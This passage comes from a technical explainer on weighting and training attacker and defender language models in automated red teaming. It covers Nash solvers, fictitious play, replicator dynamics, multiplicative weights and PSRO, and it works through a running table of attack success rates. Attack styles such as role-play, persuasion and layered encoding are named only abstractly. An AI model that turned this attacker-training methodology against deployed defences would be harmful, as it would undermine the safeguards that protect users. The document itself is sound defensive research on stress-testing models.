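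It also brings back the forgetting problem that the pool was meant to solve. A and B get no weight in the new table because D3 already handles them, although A still succeeds 80% of the time against D1 and B 60% against D2. A new defender trained only against C may not handle A and B, and the developer will find out only by testing it against them. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and warn that its adversarial view may not suit automated curricula, which are close to a defender's training schedule.

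### Sparse weights and ties

Even without a saddle point, Nash weights tend to be sparse, meaning that many models get zero. A zero-sum table always has an equilibrium that gives positive weight to at most as many attackers as there are defenders. With thirty attackers and five defenders, a solver can leave out at least twenty-five attackers. Balduzzi and colleagues solved a table of 20 game-playing agents and 54 Atari environments, and called those with positive weight the "core" of each set.

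When the equilibrium is sparse, fewer entries in the payoff table need to be accurate. Lanier and colleagues show that the guarantee depends only on the rows and columns of models with positive weight. In one of their 21-by-21 games, each side's equilibrium used two strategies, so 80 of the 441 entries mattered. In another, each side used twelve, and 360 entries mattered.

The drawback is narrow training. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, had a language model write both programs that solve packing and routing problems and programs that generate difficult instances. In the only snapshot of the weights they show, one generator has most of the weight, and the next solving program is a response to it. They always took a small share of the training instances from a fixed, ordinary generator, partly to avoid specializing too early.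 The same precaution applies to red teaming. In the saddle-point example, using equal weights for 20% of training would keep A and B in use at about 7% each, but would lower the attacking side's guarantee from 0.40 to 0.37.

Some tables have many equilibria, as with the copies of A or the defender that refuses everything, and these can imply very different training schedules. A common tie-breaker is to choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy,

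$$H(x) = -\sum_i x_i \ln x_i ,$$

which spreads the weight as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) contains a short proof that this choice is unique: any average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and entropy has only one maximum on such a set. A developer can find it by solving the linear program for *v*, then maximizing entropy with *v* fixed.

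When a game has several Nash equilibria and no rule is set for choosing among them, which one a solver returns depends on its algorithm. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared solvers on 180 random matrix games with known sets of equilibria. Two of the solvers, R-NaD, which pulls its strategy towards a reference mixture that starts out uniform, and CFR+, which averages its strategies over time, both converged in 162 of the games. R-NaD found the highest-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ ended at a less even one in 94% of them. Running CFR+ for longer on one test game moved it further from the highest-entropy equilibrium.

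In red teaming, the main reason to prefer a high-entropy mixture is that it keeps more attackers in training without weakening the guarantee. High entropy does not make a mixture safer in general. Leal tested both solvers' equilibria on two matrix games against 25 opponents that played imperfectly, and the CFR+ equilibrium did better against 17 of them.

The tie-breaker also weakens the protection against copies. Against the defender that refuses everything, every attacker mixture is part of an equilibrium, so the highest-entropy choice is uniform. Copying A then raises that attack's share from a third to a half. Balduzzi and colleagues state that copies don't affect the highest-entropy equilibrium, but their proof shows only that the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium when the copied strategy's weight is split between the copies. When there are ties, a different equilibrium can then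 have the highest entropy. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to entropy itself, which counts every copy as a separate option, and proposes a version of entropy that groups strategies by how similar their payoffs are.

In general-sum games, duplicating an option can change which equilibrium the highest-entropy rule selects. Liu, Gemp and colleagues show this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Of the game's three equilibria, the one with the highest entropy has each driver swerve with probability 11/12. Duplicating the option of going straight gives that equilibrium the lowest entropy of the three, so the rule selects one where one driver always swerves and the other never does. A developer who gives attacker and defender separate payoffs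 should therefore remove duplicates before solving.

### Deploying a single defender

In the original example, the defenders' mixture achieves the value of 0.309, but no single defender in it does. The best single defender, D3, concedes 0.4 to an adversary who always uses C.

In network security, Lanier and colleagues treat the defender's equilibrium mixture as something to deploy, with the defence choosing at random among its policies. If a developer does the same with language models, the guarantee depends on the adversary not knowing which model has answered. The models differ in style, and a few harmless questions might be enough to tell them apart. An adversary who could identify the model would use A on D1, B on D2 and C on D3, and would succeed

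$$\tfrac{2}{11}(0.8) + \tfrac{3}{11}(0.6) + \tfrac{6}{11}(0.4) \approx 0.53$$

of the time. That is worse for the developer than deploying D3 alone.

Most developers will want to deploy one model, and the relevant figure for choosing it is each defender's worst result against any attacker in the pool. The average under the Nash weights does not distinguish D1, D2 and D3, which all score 0.309, although their worst results are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A newly trained defender can match the mixture's guarantee by itself only if its result against each of A, B and C is 0.309 or lower, and that guarantee covers only the attackers in the table.

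## Fictitious play and replicator dynamics

A solver can also reach equilibrium weights by starting from a rough guess and adjusting it many times. On a table of ten or twenty models, this is no faster than linear programming, but the adjustments are simple and still work when payoffs and replies are imprecise, which matters once the replies are newly trained models. The main pitfall is using the final weights instead of the average over the whole run, because with most of these methods only the average approaches equilibrium.

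### Fictitious play on the example

In each round of fictitious play, each side picks its best reply to the other side's past picks. A model's weight is the share of rounds in which its side picked it. In the version below, both sides pick at the same time, and ties go to the earlier letter or the lower number. There are no past picks in round 1, so all models tie and the sides pick A and D1.

| Rounds | Attacker picked | Defender picked | Total picks of A, B, C | Total picks of D1, D2, D3 |
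|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2–3 | A | D2 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | B | D2 | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5–11 | B | D3 | 3, 8, 0 | 1, 3, 7 |
| 12–20 | C | D3 | 3, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 16 |
| 21–25 | C | D1 | 3, 8, 14 | 6, 3, 16 |

The attacking side switches to B in round 4 because the defending side picked D2 in two of the first three rounds. Against that history, B averages 47% and A only 40%. C has the largest Nash weight but does not appear until round 12, because its small advantage against D3 makes it the best response only after the defending side has picked D3 for many rounds in a row.

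| After | Weights on A, B and C | Attackers guarantee | Defenders concede at most | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 rounds | 0.27, 0.73, 0 | 0.200 | 0.327 | 0.127 |
| 25 rounds | 0.12, 0.32, 0.56 | 0.272 | 0.344 | 0.072 |
| 100 rounds | 0.19, 0.28, 0.53 | 0.306 | 0.338 | 0.032 |
| Equilibrium | 0.18, 0.27, 0.55 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |

The last column is the exploitability within the existing pool, which is the total that both sides could gain if each switched to its best model already in the table. Going from 25 to 100 rounds cuts it by a little more than half. The individual picks never settle, and in round 100 the attacking side picks A, which has the smallest Nash weight.

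### How fast the averages converge

Robinson's convergence proof holds whatever the tie rule, and works by induction, removing one row or column at a time. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, point out that it also implies a speed. With *m* attackers and *n* defenders, the gap after *t* rounds is at most of order

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)} .$$

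For the three-by-three example, the bound shrinks as *t*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. With ten models on each side, halving it takes about 262,000 times as many. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is *t*^(−1/2) in every game, in which case four times as many rounds would be enough for a table of any size.

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows ties between replies to be broken in any way. Their game is the identity matrix, in which each attacker always beats one defender and never beats the others. They broke ties to keep the gap large, and fitted slow runs of the two-by-two game inside runs of the three-by-three game, and so on for larger games. With *n* models on each side, the gap falls only as *t*^(−1/*n*). No developer would break ties this way, and their simulations with random tie-breaking suggested that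 Karlin's rate still held.

In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved Karlin's rate for tables with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, provided each side breaks ties in a fixed order. The example fits this class once 0.2 is subtracted from every entry, which changes no best reply and leaves 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the diagonal.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted the weaker form of the conjecture, which assumes a fixed tie rule or no ties, by constructing a ten-by-ten game where the gap falls as *t*^(−1/3). Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the source of the usual 1/√*t* rate. Fictitious play chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After *t* rounds the current run is about 2√*t* rounds long, which unbalances the average by an amount of order 1/√*t*. Wang linked three copies of rock-paper-scissors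 so that play stays in one copy for a while and then moves to the next. The links cancel much of the progress, and each visit to a copy raises the gap almost as if play there had just begun. No ties occur after the first round, so changing the tie rule cannot speed up convergence.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that no single negative power of *t* bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they built a game where the gap falls as *t*^(−1/*k*), again without ties after the first round. Each game has (*k* + 1)² − 5 choices per side, so 11 choices are enough for a cube-root rate and 20 for a fourth-root rate. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer proof checker has verified it. It is still not known which properties of a table guarantee Karlin's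 rate.

These games that converge slowly have engineered payoffs, and nothing suggests that measured attack success rates would follow the same pattern. Still, their slow convergence is a reason to track the gap, which takes two lines of code, instead of running a fixed number of rounds and assuming that the weights have converged. There is little point in reducing the gap to 0.001 when each payoff entry has a standard error of 0.05.

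A developer who wants faster convergence can change how far the average moves in each round. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest pick a weight of 1/*t*. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight that makes the gap as small as possible. This rule can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors. If both sides start with rock, the best step is two thirds of the way to paper, after which paper and scissors tie as replies. If the tie rule selects paper again, the best step is zero. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore require a small minimum step, and prove that the gap then falls as 1/*t*, with a constant that depends on the game. Their method was faster than ordinary fictitious play on the random games they tested.

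### When the weights do not settle

Robinson proved that the averages approach the set of equilibria, but if there are several, the weights may keep moving among them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) begins with two identical rows, which in a red-team table would be two copies of one attacker. If ties go to the first copy, it gets all of their joint weight. If ties are broken by a coin flip, each copy gets half. Other tie-breaking rules make the split oscillate forever.

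Moon proves that on some tables, fictitious play started without a history never settles on one set of weights, whatever the tie rule. In one example, read as a red-team table, the first attacker always beats the first defender and never beats the second, the second attacker does the opposite, and each beats a third defender 25% of the time. The defending side's only equilibrium strategy is the third defender, but the attacking side can give its first attacker any weight from a quarter to three quarters. The success rate that the attackers' weights guarantee still converges to 25%, but two developers who stop after different numbers of rounds could end up with quite different training schedules.

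### Approximate replies and shrinking steps

Ordinary fictitious play assumes that each side finds an exact best reply. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, showed how much error the process can absorb. If σₙ stands for the two sides' mixtures after round *n*, their update is

$$\sigma_{n+1} = (1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma_n + \alpha_{n+1}\,(b_n + M_{n+1}) .$$

Here *b*ₙ is a pair of replies that each come within εₙ of the best possible payoff, αₙ is the step size, and *M*ₙ is random disturbance. The averages still approach the set of equilibria in any two-player zero-sum game if three conditions hold:

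- the reply error εₙ shrinks to zero, at any speed
- the steps αₙ shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite
- the disturbances cancel out over time

Setting αₙ = 1/*n*, with no errors or disturbances, gives ordinary fictitious play.

The condition on the steps allows recent rounds to count for more. With a step of 1/*n*, the pick in round 100 moves the average by 1%. With 1/√*n*, it moves the average by 10%, and the poor early picks lose weight sooner. Leslie and Collins tried the 1/√*n* step on matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. They also tried 1/log(*n* + 2), which meets the conditions too. After 200 rounds, that step was still about 0.19, and the average swung too widely to look convergent.

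They also note that the payoffs may change during the run, as long as they converge. A developer could therefore start solving with 20 conversations per entry and keep adding more. As the sampling errors vanish, a best reply in the measured table becomes a nearly best reply in the true one, and the weights approach a true equilibrium, apart from any bias in the judge. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover reply errors that stay at a fixed size. Such errors matter most when fictitious play runs between trained models, because reinforcement learning does not guarantee that replies will keep improving.

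### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology, where a type spreads through a population if it reproduces faster than average. In a payoff table, an attacker gains weight in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the attackers' average. A defender gains weight if it concedes less than the average. With attacker weights *x*, defender weights *y* and payoff table *A*, the two-sided equations are

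$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\left[(Ay)_k - x^{\mathsf T}Ay\right], \qquad \frac{dy_j}{dt} = y_j\left[x^{\mathsf T}Ay - (x^{\mathsf T}A)_j\right] .$$

(*Ay*)ₖ is attacker *k*'s success rate against the current mixture of defenders, (*x*ᵀ*A*)ⱼ is the success rate of the current mixture of attackers against defender *j*, and *x*ᵀ*Ay* is the overall success rate.

Suppose both sides of the example start with uniform weights. A, B and C then succeed 40%, 33% and 27% of the time, with an average of 33%. A's weight grows at a rate of 6.7% per unit of time, C's shrinks at the same rate, and B's doesn't change. A's Nash weight is only 0.18, so A starts above its equilibrium weight and moves further away. This happens because the equation responds only to current payoffs, and A currently does well because D1 has a third of the defending weight, nearly twice its equilibrium share.

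Meanwhile, the defending side moves from D1 to D3, which lowers A's payoff and raises C's. Once A's payoff falls below the average, A loses weight. When A is rare, D1 is a good choice again, because only A does well against it. As D1 returns, A gains weight again and the cycle repeats.

### Why the weights circle

The weights circle because they keep a fixed distance from the equilibrium, in a particular sense. Let *x*\* and *y*\* be equilibrium weights that are all positive, and consider the quantity

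$$G = -\sum_i x_i^* \ln x_i - \sum_j y_j^* \ln y_j .$$

Substituting the replicator equations gives *G* a rate of change of *x*ᵀ*Ay*\* − *x*\*ᵀ*Ay*. When every model has positive weight in the equilibrium, both terms equal the value of the game, so *G* stays constant. In the example, *G* is 2.20 at uniform weights and 1.99 at the equilibrium, so a path that starts from uniform weights can never reach the equilibrium.

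*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a similar result for a wide family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Switching to another rule in this family changes the shape of the path but does not stop the cycling.

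The time average does converge, and the reason takes only a few lines. Dividing the attackers' equation by *x*ₖ gives the growth rate of ln *x*ₖ. Averaged from time 0 to *T*, this becomes

$$\frac{\ln x_k(T) - \ln x_k(0)}{T} = (A\bar y)_k - \bar u ,$$

where *ȳ* is the average defender mixture and *ū* the average success rate. Because *G* is constant, no weight can come close to zero, so the left side vanishes as *T* grows. Every attacker then does equally well against *ȳ*, and no attacker can exploit it. The same argument applies to the defenders.

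Mertikopoulos and colleagues also bound how much each side could have gained in hindsight. For three models per side and a uniform start, their bound implies a gap of at most 2 ln 3 / *t* between the averages, or 0.022 after 100 units of time. Fictitious play had a gap of 0.032 after 100 rounds, although simulating one unit of time may take many small steps. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes how the time averages of replicator paths behave in the long run like best-response dynamics, the continuous process that fictitious play follows as its steps shrink.

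The choice between the average and the last point also matters in practice. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite the meta-solver in PSRO and tested the results on 18 small games with exact payoffs, such as simplified poker and liar's dice. When they reduced the best design to its essentials, they kept a solver that returns time-averaged weights because it had worked better than one that returns the last point.

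If no equilibrium uses every model, some models stop cycling. Boone and Piliouras (2019) prove in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that strategies outside every equilibrium vanish in zero-sum evolutionary games. In the earlier saddle-point table, the last point converges to the same narrow schedule that linear programming gives, with all the weight on C and D3. Close to that point, A earns 0.2 and C earns 0.4, so the ratio of A's weight to C's shrinks by about 18% per unit of time.

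### A minimum weight for every attacker

Lanctot and colleagues address this with projected replicator dynamics. After each small step, the solver checks whether any weight has fallen below a floor. If so, it moves the weights to the nearest mixture that respects the floor. For a pool of *N* attackers, the floor is

$$x_k \ge \frac{\gamma}{N} ,$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the total weight the solver must spread evenly.

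With γ = 0.4 and three attackers, each gets a weight of at least 0.133. All three Nash weights in the original example are higher, so the floor does not exclude the equilibrium. In the saddle-point table, A and B get 0.133 each and C gets 0.733. Keeping A and B in training lowers the attackers' guarantee from 0.40 to 0.35.

The floor ensures that a new defender trains against every known attacker, including those that the current defenders already handle. Lanctot and colleagues argue that a model trained only against equilibrium opponents cannot be expected to cope with situations that those opponents never create. The floor also keeps every attacker's weight above zero. Because the replicator equation multiplies each change by the current weight, an attacker whose weight reached zero could never return, even if a later defender were helpless against it. Finally, the floor provides some matches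 with every model, which a solver needs when it estimates payoffs from sampled matches instead of a complete table.

The best floor depends on the goal. Lanctot and colleagues tested several values of γ in Leduc poker, which uses six cards, with a parallel version of their method that estimates payoffs as it runs. A γ of 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, measured against best responses from the whole game, not just the pool. A γ of 0.1 was best for winning against fixed, weaker opponents. These results aren't evidence about language models, but a developer faces a similar choice between covering the whole pool and concentrating on the attackers that matter most now.

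The floor weakens the protection against copies, since every copy gets its own minimum. If a pool contains B, C and ten copies of A, a γ of 0.4 gives the copies a combined weight of at least a third, while their combined Nash weight is 0.18. A developer should therefore merge near-duplicates before setting a floor.

### Multiplicative weights

Computers work in steps, and the most common discrete relative of the replicator equation is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. Each attacker's weight grows by a factor that depends exponentially on its payoff:

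$$x_k' = \frac{x_k\, e^{\eta (Ay)_k}}{\sum_i x_i\, e^{\eta (Ay)_i}} .$$

The step size η controls how strongly the weights react. The defending side uses the same formula with −η, so defenders that concede more lose weight.

With η = 1 and uniform weights, the factors for A, B and C are e^0.400 = 1.492, e^0.333 = 1.396 and e^0.267 = 1.306. Dividing each by their sum of 4.193 gives new weights of 0.356, 0.333 and 0.311. The defenders' weights move to 0.311 for D1, 0.333 for D2 and 0.356 for D3. This shift lowers A's success rate from 40% to 38.7% in the next step, so its advantage begins to shrink.

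These steps gradually drift outward from the replicator's closed path, because each one moves in a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) where the path curves. For small cycles in the example, one circuit with η = 1 takes about 58 steps and ends about 40% further from the equilibrium than it began. With η = 0.1, a circuit takes about 580 steps and ends 3.5% further out, so smaller steps slow the drift without removing it. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes the drift to extreme mixtures as inevitable even when the equilibrium uses every strategy. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when play is randomly sampled, behaviour concentrates near pairs of pure strategies.

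A developer who runs multiplicative weights for a long time and uses the final weights may therefore give almost all the training to one attacker, and which one depends on when the run stops. Using the average of the weights over the run avoids this, and the average's gap falls as 1/√*t* if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

Optimistic multiplicative weights, a small change to the update, make the last point converge as well. They replace the current payoff in the exponent with twice the current payoff minus the previous one, which extrapolates the latest trend and turns each step slightly inwards. In the example with η = 1, a small cycle now shrinks by about 29% per circuit. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) proves that the last point converges for a broad class of problems that includes every zero-sum table, if the step size is small enough.

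The last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can take very long to approach equilibrium. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat et al. (2026) run two games with two strategies per side for 1,500 steps each. The last iterate approaches an equilibrium of 0.5 and 0.5 much faster than one of 0.9 and 0.1. When a weight is close to zero, each step removes very little of the remaining distance, and the required time grows exponentially as the smallest equilibrium weight shrinks. Red-team tables may well have such equilibria, since an attacker that is useful against only one rare defender can get a weight of 1% or 2%. The average iterate is safer here too, because its gap to equilibrium falls as 1/*t*, according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025).

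### Comparing the solvers

None of these methods removes measurement error from a fixed table. Fictitious play and the averages of the unprojected dynamics approach the equilibria of the measured table if run for long enough, so a small error that makes those equilibria jump also changes the long-run results. Over a run of fixed length, however, the outputs of replicator dynamics and multiplicative weights vary smoothly with the table's entries. The earlier change in C's success rate against D3 from 0.21 to 0.19, which reduced C's Nash weight to zero, barely alters the average of a short run from uniform weights. Stopping early provides this stability but leaves a larger gap.

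If a second copy of A is added, fictitious play with the tie rule used above never picks it, so the run is the same as without it. Under replicator dynamics and multiplicative weights, the two copies always grow at the same rate, so they keep the ratio they started with. Their joint weight starts too high if every model begins with an equal share, but its average still approaches A's Nash weight of 0.18.

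| Solver | Output to use | Speed | Errors in the table | Copies of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Exact equilibrium, often with many zeros | Immediate for a small table | Weights can jump | Joint weight unchanged; the solver decides the split |
| Fictitious play | Average of all picks | Gap falls as 1/√*t* in the example, more slowly in some games | Weights can jump | Joint weight unchanged; the tie rule decides the split |
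| Replicator dynamics | Time average | Gap falls as 1/*t* in continuous time | Smooth in short runs, jumps in long ones | Average joint weight approaches the Nash weight; starting weights decide the split |
| Projected replicator dynamics | Time average, with a floor under every weight | Gap may stop above zero if the floor excludes the equilibrium | No attacker drops out because of an error | Each copy adds its own minimum weight |
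| Multiplicative weights | Average | Gap falls as 1/√*t* with shrinking steps | Same as replicator dynamics | Same as replicator dynamics |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Average, or the last point after a long run | Gap of the average falls as 1/*t*; the last point can be extremely slow | Same as replicator dynamics | Same as replicator dynamics |

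## Adding attackers by best response

A solver can only weight attackers that are already in the table. If nobody has trained a persuasion attacker, no set of weights will show that the defender is weak against persuasion. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use the weights to train new attackers and defenders, add them to the table, and then solve the table again.

### The loop

The developer starts with at least one attacker and one defender, then repeats four steps:

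1. Measure the entries missing from the payoff table.
2. Run a meta-solver on the table to get a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders.
3. Train a new attacker against the defender mixture and a new defender against the attacker mixture.
4. Add both new models to their pools.

The old models stay frozen during step 3, and the training program draws one of them from the mixture as the learning model's opponent in each conversation. Lanctot and colleagues point out that fixed opponents turn the task into ordinary reinforcement learning, because the learner's environment no longer changes. The developer stops after a set number of rounds, or when neither new model clearly improves on the pool.

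Suppose the only possible models are A, B, C, D1, D2 and D3 from the three-by-three example, and training always finds an exact best response, with ties going to the earlier letter or lower number. The developer starts with A and D1 and uses Nash weights.

| Round | Attacker weights | Defender weights | Attack success rate | Model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D1 | 0.80 | D2 |
| 2 | A | D2 | 0.20 | B |
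| 3 | 0.4 A, 0.6 B | 0.4 D1, 0.6 D2 | 0.44 | D3 |
| 4 | Any mix of A and B | D3 | 0.20 | C |
| 5 | 0.18 A, 0.27 B, 0.55 C | 0.18 D1, 0.27 D2, 0.55 D3 | 0.31 | None |

Only one side adds a model each round, because the other side's best response is already in its pool. The attack success rate jumps up and down as each side counters the other, so a fall from one round to the next is poor evidence that the defenders are becoming safer.

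Training each new model from scratch wastes effort on relearning basic behaviour. Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version avoids some of this by fixing the number of rounds in advance and training the models for every round at once. Each model trains against copies of opponents from its own round or earlier ones, and the program refreshes these copies periodically. The copies are always slightly out of date, so the result only approximates PSRO.

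### Known methods as special cases

The choice of weights in step 2 determines which older method the loop reproduces.

| Where the weight goes | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The opponent that is still learning | Independent reinforcement learning, with both sides learning at once |
| The newest finished opponent | Iterated best response, or alternating training |
| All finished opponents equally | Fictitious play between trained models |
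| A Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that alternating training cannot converge if every equilibrium is mixed, as in the example with role-play and persuasion. It can also generalize worse than PSRO. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *PoolFlip*, simulated a contest for control of computer systems. When facing a type of attacker absent from their training, defenders trained with PSRO earned about twice the reward of those trained by iterated best response.

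Uniform sampling, often treated as the naive baseline, is fictitious play within this loop, so the theory of fictitious play applies to it. Robinson's proof covers exact best responses, and Leslie and Collins's covers approximate ones whose errors shrink to zero. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) found in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that uniform sampling did about as well as Nash weights in two resource-allocation games.

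The theory holds only if the developer keeps repeated models in the pool. In fictitious play, an attacker that was the best reply five times counts five times. Suppose all six models of the example are in the pools and the developer discards copies. Under equal weights, A is the best attacker and D3 the best defender, but both are already in the pools, so the weights never change. If the developer keeps the copies, the weight on D3 grows each round. After three extra copies of D3, C becomes the best attacker, and in the long run the averages approach equilibrium. Merging duplicates makes sense before setting a minimum weight for every attacker, but fictitious play doesn't work without them. Copies from several training runs against the same mixture don't serve this purpose, because they add weight without recording a new reply.

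### Exploitability inside and outside the pool

The gap that fictitious play narrowed in the example is the exploitability within the pool. With attacker weights *x*, defender weights *y* and payoff table *A*, it equals

$$E_{\text{pool}}(x,y) = \max_i\,(Ay)_i - \min_j\,(x^{\mathsf T}A)_j .$$

When both sides of the example play uniformly, the overall success rate is 0.333. The attacking side could raise it to 0.400 by switching to A, and the defending side could lower it to 0.267 by switching to D3. The exploitability is the sum of these two gains, 0.133. Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, report the average instead, which would be 0.067 here.

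Nash weights always have zero exploitability within the pool, even if the pool contains only one poor attacker and one poor defender. To measure exploitability beyond the pool, the developer has to take the maximum over every possible attacker and the minimum over every possible defender. These larger sets include the pool, so the result is at least as large as exploitability within the pool. In the five-round run above, exploitability within the pool is zero in every round, but measured against all six models it is 0.60, 0.40, 0.24, 0.20 and finally 0.

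No one can search all possible language models, so estimating the second form in practice requires training new ones. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, estimated it in their larger games by training opponents from scratch against saved versions of the mixture. A poorly trained new opponent may do worse than the best model in the pool. If it does, the developer should use the pool's result, so that the estimate is at least as large as the figure for the pool, apart from measurement error.

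Bighashdel and colleagues explain that this estimate remains a lower bound on the true value, because a better training method might find a stronger opponent. They cite the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a mixture that nobody could beat with the resources available. For red teaming, it helps to report the attacker's and defender's gains separately, because a new attacker that succeeds more often reveals a safety problem, while a new defender that concedes less shows room for improvement.

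### Convergence and its premises

With Nash weights, the loop reaches an equilibrium of the full game if each side has finitely many pure policies and all best responses and payoffs are exact. Each new best response enlarges a pool, which can happen only finitely many times. Eventually, both best responses are already in the pools. Neither side can then do better against the other's current mixture by switching policies, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. All three conditions are doubtful for language models.

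The first problem is that there are so many policies that the bound on the number of rounds, though finite, is useless. Attackers limited to 20 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can write about 10⁹⁴ different prompts, and a pure policy for the defender must specify a reply to each one. Language models also choose their words at random, so each one is a mixed policy, while the bound comes from counting only pure ones. The loop may still need few models if few matter at equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the number of strategies in an equilibrium shrinks in many games, depending on features such as their length and how much hidden information they reveal, but nobody has established this for red teaming.

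Exact best responses are also infeasible to compute. Even without them, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, the loop converges in finite games given enough rounds, if training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. An attacker that has collapsed onto one trick may have almost no chance of finding another. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) also describe even a single exact best response as intractable in simulated network security. They train a policy by reinforcement learning and add whatever it has learned.

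Noise in the payoff table does limited harm to training, because it affects which opponents a new model meets, while the model's rewards come from fresh conversations. Noise matters more for deciding when to stop adding attackers. Suppose existing attackers succeed 31% of the time against the defender mixture and a new one succeeds 34% of the time, each measured over 100 conversations. The 3-point difference has a standard error of almost 7 points, and reducing that error to 1.5 points would take nearly 2,000 conversations for each figure. A biased judge does more harm than noise, because it distorts both the table and the rewards.

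Finally, few projects can run many rounds. Zhang and Sandholm observe that double oracle has often needed only tens or hundreds of rounds to do well in very large games. But when Ke and colleagues used a language model to write the best responses as programs, they stopped after eight rounds. A developer who stops that early needs the intermediate mixtures to be good, and the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that they are.

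### How slow double oracle can be

Zhang and Sandholm proved that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of a game's description. In one of their games, both sides pick a whole number, and the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both sides to pick the largest number allowed. But the best response to 7 is 8, because any higher number wins only 1 point, so the largest number in the pools rises by at most one per round. With numbers of 20 binary digits, there are about a million options, and the loop needs at least 350,000 rounds on average from a random start. Yet the number of states needed to describe the game grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

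A red-team version would need attacks that work best when they are just one step ahead of the defence, such as using one more layer of encoding than the defender can decode. Training would then find each layer in turn instead of jumping to the deepest one. Nothing suggests that real attacks generally follow this pattern, and the bound describes a worst case.

In the number game, each side chooses its digits without seeing the other's. Every best response and every equilibrium of the pools is unique, so the lower bound holds however the algorithm breaks ties. Some of the other lower bounds depend on tie-breaking. When both players see the full state of the game, the proofs that even an approximate equilibrium can take exponentially many rounds assume that the algorithm breaks ties between best responses in the least helpful way.

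Requiring a minimum improvement before adding a model does not help in the number game either, because every step brings a large gain. In another of the paper's games, one side picks a binary string and the other guesses it. Finding an exact equilibrium takes exponentially many rounds under any tie-breaking rule, but finding an approximate one with error *ε*, which would be good enough for most purposes, takes only about 1/*ε* rounds.

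### When more training makes the mixture worse

Double oracle can also become more exploitable from one round to the next. McAleer and colleagues show this with a game in which each side has three strategies. The entries below are the row side's payoffs.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both sides start with strategy 1. Each could gain 1 by switching to strategy 2, so the exploitability is 2. After both add strategy 2, it takes all the weight because it beats strategy 1. But strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, so exploitability rises to 4. It falls to zero only after both sides add strategy 3. In a longer version of the game, exploitability rises in every round except the last.

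Anytime double oracle prevents this by choosing each side's weights to get the best worst-case result against any opponent in the full game, not only those in the pool. With strategies 1 and 2 in the pool, it puts two thirds of the weight on strategy 1 and one third on strategy 2. No opponent can then win more than 2/3 of a point, so exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3. Adding strategies to the pool can't make the worst case worse, because the old mixture remains available.

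The method needs best responses that are new to the pool. In this example, strategies 2 and 3 are equally good replies to the anytime mixture, and a training run that kept returning strategy 2 would leave exploitability at 4/3. McAleer and colleagues warn that new best responses may be hard to find with reinforcement learning, and suggest rewarding variety.

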